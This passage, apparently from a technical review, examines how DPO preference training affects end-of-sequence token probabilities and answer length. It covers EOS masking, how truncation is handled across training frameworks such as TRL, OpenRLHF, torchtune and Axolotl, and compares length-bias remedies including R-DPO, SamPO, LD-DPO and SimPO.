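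The mask may therefore have missed the token that matters for Llama 3. The lists also come from a separate analysis of sequences of up to 2,048 tokens, whereas the standard mask uses counts from sequences of at most 512. A summary of the mask groups its tokens into function words, punctuation, markup and whitespace, with no group for special tokens. The Qwen result is better evidence that a model can do without EOS in the DPO loss, although EOS is only one of the 52 token types on that list.

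Varying the size of the mask doesn't isolate EOS either:

| Token types masked (Llama-3-8B-Instruct) | AlpacaEval 2.0 score |
|---|---|
| None (standard DPO) | 50.43% |
| About 25 | 48.15% |
| About 50 | 53.06% |
| About 100 | 42.70% |

Based on the printed ranking, the end-of-text token would stay in the loss when 25 token types are masked and drop out when 50 or 100 are masked. The best and worst results would therefore both come from runs that leave it out of the loss. The scores also measure answer quality, and Saini and colleagues don't report how often their models failed to stop.

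Their argument for the mask applies only partly to EOS. When they gave a reward model fragments containing only the frequent tokens, its rankings agreed with human preferences 51.7% of the time, close to chance, compared with 67.8% for complete responses. Frequent tokens thus carry little information about which response is better. The presence of EOS carries none, since every complete response has exactly one. But its position determines the response's length, which people often have preferences about.

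### Masking everything the two responses share

The most direct measurements of end-of-sequence behavior come from a model for practising conversation with autistic children. In *TD-DPO*, Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) wanted to keep the model from agreeing with a child's wrong answers. They built 912 training pairs, with one response a lightly edited version of the other, and applied DPO to a Qwen2.5-7B model that had already learned the task through SFT.

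They then gave the model complete reference answers and measured the probability of EOS at the end. It was substantially lower after DPO than after SFT, a fault that the formula makes possible. They also let the models continue for 16 more tokens, always taking the most probable one, and the DPO model's EOS probability stayed lower throughout.

Lai and colleagues attribute the damage to unnecessary changes in the tokens both responses share. Their remedy, TD-DPO, halves the weight of shared tokens in the rejected response and doubles the weight of the edited ones. They also tried applying the same weights to the chosen response or to both, and a strict mask that gives shared tokens no weight in either response. The repetition rate in this table is the share of four-token sequences in an answer that have already occurred in it. The last column gives the share of 182 test answers that didn't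 give in to the child's error.

| Training | Weight of shared tokens (chosen / rejected) | Average length (tokens) | Repetition rate | Did not give in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 9.54 | 0.98% | 58.24% |
| Standard DPO | 1 / 1 | 17.76 | 4.13% | 86.81% |
| Reweighted chosen response | 0.5 / 1 | 17.16 | 5.28% | 80.77% |
| Reweighted both responses | 0.5 / 0.5 | 11.00 | 1.41% | 90.11% |
| Strict mask | 0 / 0 | 9.32 | 0.45% | 87.91% |
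| TD-DPO | 1 / 0.5 | 7.75 | 0.33% | 92.31% |

Compared with standard DPO, the strict mask nearly halved the average answer length and removed about nine-tenths of the repetition, bringing both slightly below their SFT levels. The model also resisted the child's errors slightly more often than the standard DPO model did. Lai and colleagues still count the mask as a failure because its answers were longer and more repetitive than TD-DPO's. They conclude that shared tokens act as anchors and should keep some weight.

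The comparison with TD-DPO also changes two things at once, because TD-DPO reweights only the rejected response. Compared with the version that reweights both responses, which is a closer match, removing shared tokens completely made answers shorter and less repetitive, though it also made the model give in slightly more often. If anything, these results favour masking, at least on replies of about ten tokens, and they don't show that it causes longer answers.

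The results with uneven weights fit the earlier derivation, provided that EOS counts as a shared token. When the chosen response had a weight of 0.5 and the rejected response a weight of 1, the downward push on EOS had twice the weight of the upward push, and the answers were long and repetitive. Swapping the weights favored the upward push, and the answers were the shortest of all. Standard DPO weights both responses equally, but its downward push strengthens as EOS becomes less likely after the rejected response.

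Lai and colleagues identify shared tokens by finding the longest stretches of text the two responses have in common, but they don't say whether this search includes the EOS token. If it doesn't, EOS may have kept its full weight or even received the doubled weight of an edited token. If it does, the same reweighting still affected every other shared token. Any of these changes could have caused the repetition, because a model that has started to loop will often give EOS a low probability as a result.

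### When the ending is the mistake

Meta's argument depends on the assumption that the end marker carries no information about which response is better. This is plausible when two complete answers differ in accuracy or tone, but not when the rejected response is worse because it stops too soon, for example after answering only half of the question. In that case, training should lower the probability of EOS at that point, but the mask removes this signal. The model can still learn from the chosen response's extra text, but only indirectly.

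In the opposite case, the rejected response gives a good answer and then rambles. Masking EOS removes little of the training signal, because the fault lies in the extra sentences, which remain in the loss.

The effect of masking the EOS token in the DPO loss depends on the output format. Fodeh and colleagues made some of their rejected responses by deleting a record from a correct list or adding a false one, so these pairs concern where the list should end. In such a list, the closing bracket mostly determines where the output ends, and the EOS token follows it, so masking EOS would do little harm. Ordinary prose has no closing bracket, so the EOS token itself determines where the response ends.

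*Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes the opposite approach to Meta's, used for the Ling models. The developers ran an extra phase of DPO on pairs with identical reasoning but different formatting, and masked everything except the formatting. This reduced the penalties for formatting errors in their tests. They masked the reasoning so that DPO wouldn't penalize it in the rejected responses, and Meta masked the termination tokens out of the same concern. Which tokens should be masked depends on how the responses in a pair differ.

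Whether or not Meta's explanation is correct, the mask helps when truncation has removed the EOS token from only one response in a pair. Standard DPO would then push the probability of EOS in only one direction, and the mask prevents that.

Four training runs on the same model and the same complete pairs would separate the possible causes. Two would keep the termination tokens in the DPO loss and two would mask them, and one run of each kind would include the likelihood term. The useful measurements are the stopping probability after complete answers and at sentence ends where the answer should continue, and the share of answers that reach the length limit. If Meta's explanation is right, stopping probability after complete answers should drop in the run with neither the mask nor the likelihood term, and the mask alone should prevent most of that drop. If the two runs without the likelihood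 term deteriorate equally, the damage comes from changes to the rest of the text rather than from the termination tokens in the loss.

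## Truncated preference pairs in open-source training frameworks

Meta's mask removes the EOS token from both responses in a preference pair. Standard DPO leaves EOS in the loss, but training software truncates sequences that exceed a length limit, and cutting off the end of a long response removes its EOS token. If the other response fits within the limit, it keeps its EOS token, and DPO pushes the probability of stopping in only one direction.

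### A long response paired with a short one

DPO in TRL has a default limit of 1,024 tokens. According to Hugging Face's *Reducing Memory Usage*, this limit applies to the prompt and response together. Suppose a pair has a 200-token prompt, a 900-token chosen response and a 500-token rejected response, counting each response's EOS token. The prompt and chosen response total 1,100 tokens, 76 over the limit. TRL keeps the start of the sequence, so it cuts the chosen response to 824 tokens and removes its EOS token. The prompt and rejected response total 700 tokens, so TRL doesn't truncate them.

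As derived for Llama 3, DPO pushes the EOS logit up at the end of the chosen response and down at the end of the rejected one, in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability of EOS at that position. If truncation removes only the chosen response's EOS, only the downward push remains. The table shows the net push on EOS, assuming the model represents the two endings so similarly that an update at one changes the other equally. It omits the factor shared by all tokens in the pair.

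| Stopping probability at both endings | Complete pair | Chosen response loses EOS | Rejected response loses EOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

An SFT loss on the chosen response, like the one Meta added, can't restore the balance within a pair if truncation has removed the chosen response's EOS token, because the SFT loss is computed on the same truncated response. It can help only through other pairs whose chosen responses are complete.

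When only the rejected response is truncated, it loses its EOS token, and the only direct effect of training on EOS is to raise its probability at the end of the chosen response. This effect weakens as the probability approaches 1, so it does little harm at the end of a complete answer. But some sentence breaks in the middle of an answer resemble the end of one, and if EOS becomes more likely there too, answers get shorter.

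The overall effect on a model depends on which kind of pair is more common. If a dataset has equal numbers of both, their effects roughly cancel. But people often prefer the longer of two answers, and in data that reflects this preference, the chosen response will exceed the limit more often. Pairs in which both responses are too long have no such effect, since both lose their EOS tokens.

The effect also depends on how many pairs are truncated. Suppose one pair in twenty loses only the EOS token of its chosen response, and the other pairs' effects on the stopping probability cancel out. In this simplified model, that probability falls one-twentieth as fast as it would if every pair had the same fault. Responses in Llama 3's preference data averaged 284 tokens, so a limit of 1,024 would probably truncate few such pairs unless the prompts were long. Long programs, essays and written-out reasoning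 are more likely to be truncated.

### Why the same cut does less harm in SFT

In the discussion *eos token is truncated when max_length is shorter than the total input*, a user fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct noticed that long examples were losing their EOS tokens and asked whether this needed fixing. A respondent recommended dropping whole messages that don't fit as the safest approach, and added that truncation shouldn't matter as long as the target for the last remaining token is the token that followed it in the original text.

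That is broadly right for SFT, where each position has its own target. At any point before the cut, the same proportion of examples end as in the full data, so the loss still pulls the stopping probability towards the correct value. The model gets no information about what comes after the cut. If most long examples exceed the limit, the training data contains few endings of long answers, but nothing in it trains the model to continue those answers forever.

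In DPO, the EOS probability has no target of its own, so removing one of the two opposing pushes leaves the other unopposed.

### What each framework does with the pair

In March 2026, TRL's maintainers discussed albertvillanova's proposal to simplify truncation in DPO. One of them, qgallouedec, looked at how five other frameworks handle long sequences and found that they usually keep the start. LLaMA-Factory mostly does this, and Unsloth mostly leaves truncation to TRL. Keeping the start removes the EOS token from the chosen response in the example but not from the rejected one.

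OpenRLHF also cuts the sequence, but then forces the last token to be EOS. Both responses in the example therefore have an EOS token, but the one in the chosen response follows its 823rd token, probably in the middle of a sentence. If the model gave EOS a probability of 0.0001 at that point, training pushes EOS up there about 100 times as strongly as it pushes EOS down at the end of a rejected response where the model gave it a probability of 0.99.

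The model can also reduce the loss a great deal by learning this false ending. When β is 0.1, the updates shrink to a tenth of their initial size once the difference between the two summed log-ratios reaches about 29. Raising the EOS probability at the false ending from 0.0001 to 0.5 adds 8.5 to that difference. The model may therefore learn to stop mid-sentence. It could also learn something narrower, such as stopping near the length limit, which would rarely matter in use if most answers are much shorter.

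If the rejected response is the long one, DPO lowers an EOS probability that was already close to zero. This is correct, since the model shouldn't stop mid-sentence, but it is also an easy way to reduce the loss. Lowering the probability from 0.0001 to 0.00000001 adds 9.2 to the difference without visibly changing the model's answers. The model then learns less from the pair about which response is better.

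OpenRLHF's convention would make more sense for training a reward model that reads its score at the EOS token, because every response then has one. The framework still has to insert the correct token. At release, Llama 3's configuration files named a different EOS token from the one its chat models produce, so software that relied on those files would end truncated responses with one token and complete responses with another.

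PyTorch's fine-tuning library, torchtune, truncates on the right by default and can also truncate on the left. The documentation page *truncate* describes an option to replace the last remaining token with EOS. The result matches OpenRLHF's if the code that prepares the pair uses this option, and TRL's otherwise.

qgallouedec found that Axolotl avoids the problem by dropping pairs that are too long. According to its *Config Reference*, Axolotl can drop an example above the limit, truncate it, or stop with an error. It drops such examples by default, for compatibility with earlier versions. With a limit of 1,024, the pair in the example is dropped, so it neither raises nor lowers the probability of EOS.

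Software can also shorten the prompt before touching the responses. According to a comment in PyTorch's torchtune code, the original DPO code did this, but torchtune does not. Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, documents a similar rule for its training software. The settings for which end to keep apply only to the prompt. If the software also has to shorten the response, it removes tokens from the end, and it skips any sequence that still doesn't fit. In the example, the software could remove all 76 excess tokens from the prompt, so both responses would keep their EOS tokens.

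| Framework | What remains of the chosen response | EOS tokens in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| TRL, Unsloth, LLaMA-Factory (mostly) | First 824 tokens | Rejected response only |
| OpenRLHF | First 823 tokens, then EOS | Both, with a false ending in the chosen response |
| torchtune, without the EOS option | First 824 tokens | Rejected response only |
| torchtune, with the EOS option | First 823 tokens, then EOS | Both, with a false ending in the chosen response |
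| Axolotl | Nothing, because the whole pair is dropped | Neither |
| Cerebras | All 900 tokens, after a shorter prompt | Both |

### What TRL's keep_end setting did

TRL's truncation_mode setting determines which end of a long sequence to cut. The value keep_start removes tokens from the end, as in the example, while keep_end removes them from the beginning. With keep_end, the prompt loses 76 tokens and the chosen response stays whole, so both EOS tokens remain in the loss.

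However, the two responses no longer follow the same prompt. The chosen response follows only the last 124 tokens of the prompt, while the rejected response follows all 200. The missing tokens may include the developer's instructions or the start of the question. A response longer than 1,024 tokens would lose the entire prompt and its own opening.

In long conversations, however, keep_end can preserve text that keep_start cuts. If the earlier turns take up 1,000 tokens, keep_start leaves 24 tokens of each response, and if they take up 1,024 or more, it leaves none. The summed log-ratios are then both zero, so the loss is constant at log 2 (about 0.69) and the model learns nothing from the pair.

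TRL 0.16.0 had a fault that undid the main advantage of keep_end. In *keep_end can cause NaNs in output logs*, jdebaer reported that the trainer padded all sequences in a batch to equal length before keeping the last 1,024 positions. For a short answer, these positions could all be padding. The loss mask was then all zeros, and the answer's summed log-probability was 0. The trainer also tried to average an empty set of values, which put a NaN ("not a number") in the logs and led jdebaer to the fault.

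If the pair from the example had shared a batch with a 2,000-token sequence, with all padding on the right, the trainer would have discarded the first 976 positions. The rejected response and its prompt take up only 700, so the trainer would have removed them entirely. It would have kept the last 124 tokens of the chosen response, including EOS, without the prompt.

jdebaer guessed that the fault might be harmless, but the formula suggests otherwise. If the trainer cut the reference model's input in the same way, the empty response would contribute a log-ratio of zero, and the loss would depend entirely on the other response. Training would then raise the probability of those last 124 chosen tokens, or lower it if the rejected response was the long one. So the fault could also produce a one-sided push on EOS, except that here the shorter response lost its EOS token. jdebaer planned to filter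 out both responses whenever either had a log-probability of 0, which would prevent this.

Later code avoids the fault by truncating each sequence before padding it. Hugging Face now tells users who write their own collator to do the same, because the trainer doesn't truncate the batch afterwards.

### How TRL settled on keeping the start

TRL once had separate limits for prompts and responses too. In a test from its 2025 code, Hugging Face used the prompt "The sky is" with the responses " blue" and " green". The code added an EOS token to each response and then cut the response to one token, which left the word and removed EOS. This was the test's expected output, so developers had specified the loss of EOS as normal behavior. A response limit of 824 tokens would have removed EOS from the 900-token response but not from the 500-token one, just as the combined limit does.

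In older versions, keep_end was also the default. By April 2026, Hugging Face listed keep_start as the default and keep_end as an alternative. The guide *Migrating from TRL v0 to v1* mentions two changed defaults, neither about truncation, so the switch probably came before version 1. Someone who upgraded and reran an old script with the same settings could therefore have lost EOS tokens that the earlier version kept.

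albertvillanova wanted to remove truncation_mode altogether and always keep the start, in order to simplify the code and stop supporting behavior that was rare or possibly undesirable. The comparison with other frameworks supported this, since qgallouedec found that they rarely made keep_end the default and in several cases didn't offer it. But qgallouedec didn't want to rush the change before version 1. He also suggested a future option to drop long examples, which he thought made more sense than truncating them.

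On 6 April he proposed keeping truncation_mode so that it could later accept "drop", and deprecating "keep_start", apparently a slip for "keep_end". albertvillanova agreed and closed the original proposal. The discussion was about simplicity and common practice, and nobody raised the unequal treatment of EOS. qgallouedec decided against checking research papers because it would take too long and probably lead to the same conclusion. The choice of keep_start therefore reflects convention, and no one involved tested its effect on stopping.

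Hugging Face has since deprecated keep_end in *TRL* and plans to remove it in version 2.0.0. The development documentation from when 1.10.0 was the latest stable release lists keep_start as the only supported value and has no option to drop long examples. The removal had not happened by late August 2026, when the newest release in the package listing was 1.12.0.

### Dropping, shortening or masking

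Hugging Face has removed the separate length limits for prompts and responses, and advises users to filter out long examples or shorten them before training. The 2025 code added an EOS token to every response it tokenized, including any that the user had already shortened. If the current code does the same, shortening responses in advance would create the same false endings as OpenRLHF, while filtering out the whole pair would avoid them.

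However, filtering out long pairs discards useful data. The model learns nothing about preferences between long answers, even though it may have to write them. If people preferred the longer response in most of the discarded pairs, filtering also weakens the preference for length in the remaining data. Axolotl's default limit is 512 tokens for prompt and response together, so a user who doesn't raise it could lose a large part of a dataset.

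Raising the limit to 1,100 tokens would preserve the full example. Users can also turn off truncation in TRL, but long sequences take more memory, and every shorter sequence in the same batch needs more padding.

A custom collator could instead keep the shortened pair and, if only one response has lost its EOS token, mask the other's. In the example, DPO would still compare 824 tokens of the chosen response with 499 of the rejected one, without directly raising or lowering the probability of EOS. This would apply Meta's mask only to those pairs, so any harm that EOS tokens cause in complete pairs would remain.

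### An effect of unknown size

There appears to be no published experiment comparing the stopping probability of one model trained under several of these conventions. The one-sided push follows from the DPO formula, but its size in practice is unknown. Lai and colleagues measured a lower EOS probability after DPO, but their model's replies averaged about ten to twenty tokens, so truncation is an unlikely cause.

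A developer can check how exposed a dataset is by counting the pairs in which only the chosen response exceeds the length limit and the pairs in which only the rejected response does. TRL's standard training metrics don't include these counts. Hugging Face provides a tool for plotting sequence lengths, but a plot of individual lengths doesn't show how responses are paired. If the first count is much larger, the developer can train once with truncation and once with the affected pairs removed, then measure the EOS probability after complete answers that neither run has seen. A third run that instead removes the same number of complete pairs would help separate the effect of truncation from that of having less data.

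## Longer answers after DPO

Truncated preference pairs can make DPO lower the probability of the EOS token, but answers also get longer when every pair is complete. In that case, the model still stops, but it does so later.

### Twice as long as the training data

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) gave the first detailed account of how answers grow longer under DPO in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on two datasets of human judgments: Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, and TL;DR, a set of Reddit post summaries. People had preferred slightly longer responses in both datasets.

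| Dataset | Average chosen response (tokens) | Average rejected response (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful and Harmless | 79.6 | 75.7 |
| TL;DR | 37.9 | 35.2 |

In samples of 256 answers from each trained model, the DPO answers were about twice as long on average as the responses in the data, and smaller values of β gave longer answers. In a dialogue run with β at 0.1, answers grew to almost twice the length of the SFT model's within the first tenth of an epoch. GPT-4 compared the answers with the dataset's preferred responses, and the model's win rate was highest at that point. Further training made the answers longer but did not improve the win rate.

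### How a slight preference grows

It seems odd that a gap of three or four tokens could double the length of an answer. Part of the explanation is that β amplifies whatever preference the data contains. If DPO reaches the optimum of the objective it derives from, the model's probability for a response is proportional to

p_ref(response) × exp( reward / β )

Suppose the reference model reaches the end of a sentence and either stops, with a probability of 0.5, or writes one more sentence and then stops. Suppose also that people prefer the version with the extra sentence 55% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.2. For the three values of β that Park and colleagues used, the optimum gives:

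| β | Probability of stopping before the extra sentence |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 |

When β is 0.1, a 55% preference for the longer version becomes an 88% chance that the model writes it. This figure comes from the formula and assumes that training reaches the optimum, which real runs may not do. Park and colleagues also measured longer answers after DPO.

They also looked for the cause in DPO's implicit reward, which is β times a response's summed log-ratio. This reward had little or no correlation with length on responses from the dataset, but length explained 30–46% of the reward's variance on the DPO model's own answers. They concluded that DPO exploits length outside its training data, much as RLHF models exploit a reward model.

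Some correlation between length and implicit reward is unavoidable, which weakens that evidence. When a model samples its own tokens, the expected log-ratio at each step is the KL divergence between its distribution and the reference model's, which is never negative. Longer samples include more of these terms, so they tend to get a higher implicit reward even if the model has no preference for length.

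### The length regularizer

Park and colleagues added a penalty of α per token to the reward. Write m, as before, for β times the difference between the two summed log-ratios, and L_c and L_r for the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses. The loss of their method, R-DPO, is

loss = −log σ( m + α × (L_c − L_r) )

If the chosen response is longer, the added term already accounts for part of the preference, so the pair changes the model less. With α at 0.01 and a chosen response 50 tokens longer than the rejected one, the pair's weight at the start of training falls from 0.50 to 0.38. If the chosen response is 50 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.62.

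Regularization brought the length of answers much closer to the SFT model's, though they were still a little longer. At the same β, it raised the win rate slightly on the dialogues and lowered it slightly on the summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. The gain was clearer between models whose answers were about equally long. Regularized models with a small β had win rates close to 20% higher on the dialogues and 15% higher on the summaries than unregularized models with β at 0.5.

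The right value of α is hard to determine from this work. For the summaries, Park and colleagues give 0.05 in one experiment and 0.2 and 0.5 in another.

### Does the objective itself favour length?

Two other groups argued that the DPO objective itself adds a length bias, on top of people's preference for longer answers. If so, cleaner data alone would not solve the problem.

DPO sums log-ratios over tokens, so a longer response has more terms. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* that DPO therefore overestimates the reward when the chosen response is longer than the rejected one, so these pairs contribute more to training, and underestimates it when the chosen response is shorter.

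The DPO gradient makes this less straightforward. It multiplies every token's update by β × σ(−m), which shrinks as m grows, so overestimating the margin reduces a pair's weight. But DPO often lowers the probability of tokens in both responses, and then the sum works the other way. Suppose the average log-ratio is −0.05 per token in chosen responses and −0.10 in rejected ones, with β at 0.1:

| Chosen / rejected length | Summed log-ratios | m | Weight σ(−m) |
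|---|---|---|---|
| 300 / 200 | −15 / −20 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| 200 / 300 | −10 / −30 | 2.0 | 0.12 |

The per-token difference is the same in both pairs, but the pair with the longer chosen response has three times the weight. The summed objective can therefore favour length, in this example by underestimating the margin of pairs whose chosen response is longer.

Lu and colleagues tested their claim on UltraFeedback, a set of about 60,000 preference pairs scored by GPT-4. They selected two subsets of 27,000 pairs, one in which the chosen response was always longer and one in which it was always shorter, and trained Tulu2-13B-SFT on each. Across five benchmarks, the model trained on longer chosen responses averaged 50.99, and the one trained on shorter chosen responses averaged only 40.59. When they trained on the same shorter chosen responses with their own method, SamPO, the average rose to 49.73.

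Only the objective changed between those last two runs, so the way DPO sums token log-probabilities clearly affects the scores. But the scores measure accuracy on tasks such as school mathematics and following instructions, so they don't show that the sum makes answers longer.

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, offer a more mathematical argument. They differentiate the DPO loss with respect to the probabilities of the two responses, and find that the ratio of the derivatives is

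(chosen derivative) / (rejected derivative) = p(rejected) / p(chosen)

A long response has a much lower probability than a short one, since each token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. Researchers infer that DPO mostly raises the probability of the chosen response when it is the longer one, and mostly lowers the probability of the rejected response when that one is longer. In the second case, the chosen response doesn't necessarily become more likely.

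This argument doesn't apply to training, because an optimizer changes the model's parameters rather than the probabilities directly. A parameter's effect on a response's probability is proportional to that probability, which cancels the 1/probability factor in the argument. In terms of log-probabilities, both responses get the same coefficient, β × σ(−m), however long they are. Only empirical results can therefore support the method that Liu, Bai and colleagues built on this argument.

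### Three ways to discount length

SamPO compares equal numbers of tokens. If k is the length of the shorter response, it draws k tokens at random from each response and computes

m = β × [ sum of r_t over k chosen tokens − sum of r_t over k rejected tokens ]

On Tulu2-13B, average answer length rose from 262 tokens after SFT to 372 after DPO, but only to 339 with SamPO. The length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score was 15.02 for DPO and 17.60 for SamPO. On the Helpful and Harmless dialogues, SamPO's answers averaged 113 tokens, compared with 250 for DPO, and its win rate was 82.8%, compared with 74.5%. SamPO also had a higher win rate than DPO on TL;DR, but its summaries were longer, at 70 tokens compared with 54.

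LD-DPO, the method of Liu, Bai and colleagues, keeps all tokens but discounts the part of the longer response that extends beyond the length of the shorter one. With k as above and w a constant between 0 and 1, each response's score is

sum of r_t for t ≤ k + w × (sum of r_t for t > k)

Setting w to 1 gives standard DPO, and setting it to 0 ignores the extra text. The best value was 0.3 for Llama2-13B-Chat, 0.5 for Llama3-8B-Instruct and 0.6 for Qwen2-7B-Instruct. Since 0 was never best, the extra text apparently contains some useful information about quality.

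Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, average over length and drop the reference model:

loss = −log σ( (β / L_c) × log p(chosen) − (β / L_r) × log p(rejected) − γ )

The constant γ sets how far the chosen response's score should exceed the rejected one's. Meng and colleagues found averaging crucial, because without it the model wrote longer and worse answers. Their reason applies mainly to objectives without a reference model. Every token's log-probability is negative, so a long response starts with a much lower sum than a short one, and training has to raise its probability more to compensate. DPO doesn't start with this gap, because every response's log-ratio to the reference model is initially zero.

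SimPO's effect on length varies greatly. When Meng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SimPO and DPO produced answers of almost the same length (1,825 and 1,837 on the AlpacaEval 2 leaderboard), and SimPO had the higher length-controlled score (44.7% against 40.3%). Their Gemma-2-9B model's answers grew from 1,571 to 1,833, while its score rose from 51.1% to 72.4%. But when Lu and colleagues trained Pythia with SimPO on the dialogues, its answers shrank to an average of 15 tokens. For example, the model wrote only "Sure!" where the preferred response offered to give the user some links.

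Liu, Bai and colleagues compared all four remedies in the same set-up. These are their AlpacaEval 2 results for two versions of Llama 3 8B, with average length in tokens followed by the length-controlled win rate:

| Method | Llama3-8B-Instruct | Llama3-8B base with SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 326 / 38.28% | 167 / 8.40% |
| DPO | 393 / 40.21% | 235 / 12.58% |
| R-DPO | 318 / 41.07% | 155 / 12.15% |
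| SamPO | 368 / 40.77% | 200 / 14.62% |
| SimPO | 374 / 39.14% | 194 / 9.96% |
| LD-DPO | 308 / 44.00% | 144 / 16.82% |

Across six models, LD-DPO answers were 8% to 39% shorter than DPO answers, and always shorter than the models' answers before preference training. The comparison probably favors LD-DPO, since its developers tried values of w from 0.1 to 1.0 but list only one setting for each competing method. R-DPO's strong effect on length in the same table is more reliable, because LD-DPO's developers had no reason to favor R-DPO.

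### Later tests with real and planted bias

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) report the most informative later test in *BA-DPO*. They trained a 0.5B Qwen model and an 8B Llama model on MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, each judged by four people. DPO lengthened the average answer by 96 tokens in the Qwen model and 68 in the Llama model.

R-DPO removed 77% of that growth in the smaller model and 89% in the larger. But Ferrara and colleagues also checked how well the models' implicit rewards predicted people's choices between new pairs of answers, with and without a large difference in length. DPO's rewards predicted better when the lengths differed greatly, a sign that it had learned to favour length. R-DPO's rewards predicted worse when the lengths differed greatly, which suggests that it had learned to favour short answers. These results used an α of 0.005. At 0.02, which Ferrara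 and colleagues cite as the published value, answers fell to 138 tokens.

SamPO's answers were no shorter than DPO's. In the smaller model they averaged 421 tokens, compared with 385 for DPO, and in the larger model the two methods had similar average lengths. A method that shortens answers on one dataset may therefore fail to do so on another.

Ferrara and colleagues' own method learns the length bias from the votes. It adds a fixed amount to m when only the chosen response is markedly longer, and subtracts it when only the rejected one is. This removed about half of the growth in answer length. They point out that one can't tell from the votes alone how much of the growth to remove, because people may prefer a longer answer for its length or because it is better.

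Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues (2025), in *One Goal, Many Challenges*, deliberately added a length bias to the training data, using UltraFeedback pairs in which the much longer response always won. When these pairs made up 30% of the data, a Llama-2-7B model trained with DPO averaged 407 tokens per response, and at 50% it averaged 418. Their method first trains the model to write long responses when it sees a trigger phrase, then uses this behavior to steer the main training away from length. With this method, the averages were 363 and 352 tokens, and win rates were higher than with DPO. The small difference between DPO's two results suggests that length doesn't rise in proportion to the share of biased pairs, at least in this range.

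*Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) reports that the R-DPO regularizer and a simple length penalty shortened answers only to a limited extent in iterative DPO, where the model repeatedly trains on new pairs made from its own answers.

Averaging remains in use. *Limite 1B* (2026) averages DPO's log-ratios over each response but keeps the reference model, and sets β to 5. It gives the usual reason, that a summed reward partly reflects length. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review, also recommends SimPO's averaging, and traces the problem to chosen responses being systematically longer than the rejected ones.

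### What each remedy does to the EOS term

None of these remedies treats the EOS token separately, but all of them change its weight. The following results are derivations from the formulas.

Averaging gives the EOS token a weight of 1/100 in a 100-token answer and 1/400 in a 400-token one. For the same pair, SamPO always includes the shorter answer's EOS token in the sum, but includes the longer answer's only a quarter of the time. LD-DPO multiplies the longer answer's EOS term by w and leaves the shorter one's at full weight. R-DPO changes the weight of the whole pair, so the two EOS tokens keep equal weight.

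These weights are only half of the matter, because every sentence end inside a response also affects the stopping probability. Consider a pair with a chosen response of 20 sentences and 400 tokens, and a rejected one of 5 sentences and 100 tokens. Suppose the stopping probability is 0.9 at the end of each response and 0.02 at every other sentence end, and that an update at one sentence end carries over fully to the others. As derived for Llama 3, an EOS token pushes the EOS logit by 1 − p, or 0.1, and a continuation pushes it the other way by p, or 0.02. The table gives the net push at the start of training:

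| Method | Weight of EOS (chosen / rejected) | Push from the EOS tokens | Push from other sentence ends | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 / 1 | 0 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| R-DPO, α = 0.005 | 0.36 / 0.36 | 0 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| LD-DPO, w = 0.5 | 0.5 / 1 | −0.05 | −0.16 | −0.21 |
| SamPO, on average | 0.25 / 1 | −0.075 | −0.015 | −0.09 |
| Averaging, rescaled | 0.25 / 1 | −0.075 | −0.015 | −0.09 |

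(The last row multiplies the averaged terms by 100, so that tokens of the shorter response again have a weight of 1.)

In standard DPO, the effects of the two EOS tokens cancel, so all the pressure towards longer answers comes from the 15 extra sentence ends in the chosen response. Each remedy reduces that pressure. But SamPO, LD-DPO and averaging also reduce the reward for stopping after the long chosen response while keeping the full penalty for stopping after the short rejected one. Truncating the chosen response unbalances the EOS tokens in the same direction.

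The imbalance matters more once the model has become less likely to stop. If the stopping probability after the rejected response has fallen to 0.5, the EOS tokens alone contribute −0.40 in DPO, −0.45 in LD-DPO and about −0.48 in SamPO. Exempting the EOS token from the discount, or masking it in both responses as Meta did, would remove this side effect.

When the rejected response is the longer one, all the signs flip. A dataset with equal numbers of both kinds of pair would produce no net push at first, except in R-DPO. In R-DPO, the pair with the shorter chosen response has a weight of 1.64 and contributes +0.49, so one pair of each kind adds up to a push of +0.38 towards stopping. R-DPO therefore favours short answers even in balanced data, which fits the reversed preference that Ferrara and colleagues measured.

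The model is too simple to explain all the results. It predicts that LD-DPO should lengthen answers less than DPO does, but LD-DPO made answers shorter than they were before training. It also doesn't predict SamPO's long answers on MultiPref. These may occur because a margin summed over fewer tokens grows more slowly, so the updates stay large for longer. Consistent with this, the SamPO models ended up further from their reference models than the DPO models did.

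### Why long rejected responses may not help

According to *Marco-o1 v2*, an obvious remedy for long answers, adding pairs in which the long response is rejected, pushes the model away from those particular texts but may not shorten its output. The paper cites Lu et al. and Liu, Bai et al. for this claim and doesn't test it separately.

An ablation by Liu, Bai and colleagues gives it some support. They applied LD-DPO's discount to only one of the two responses when training Llama3-8B-Instruct:

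| Discount applied to | Average AlpacaEval 2 answer (tokens) |
|---|---|
| Neither response (DPO) | 393 |
| Chosen response only | 352 |
| Rejected response only | 351 |
| Both (LD-DPO) | 308 |

Discounting the extra text in long rejected responses made answers 42 tokens shorter. If the model had learned to be brief from those responses, this change should have made its answers longer.

The EOS term may explain this. If the roles in the earlier pair are reversed, the rejected response has 400 tokens. At the start of training, its extra sentence ends push the EOS logit up by 0.30 in total, and the two EOS tokens cancel. But DPO also lowers the probability of EOS after the rejected response. Once that probability falls to 0.5, the EOS tokens contribute −0.40, so the pair pushes slightly towards longer answers. Discounting the extra text by half brings the total back to about zero. No one seems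 to have tested this explanation, which would require measuring the EOS probability after long rejected responses during training.

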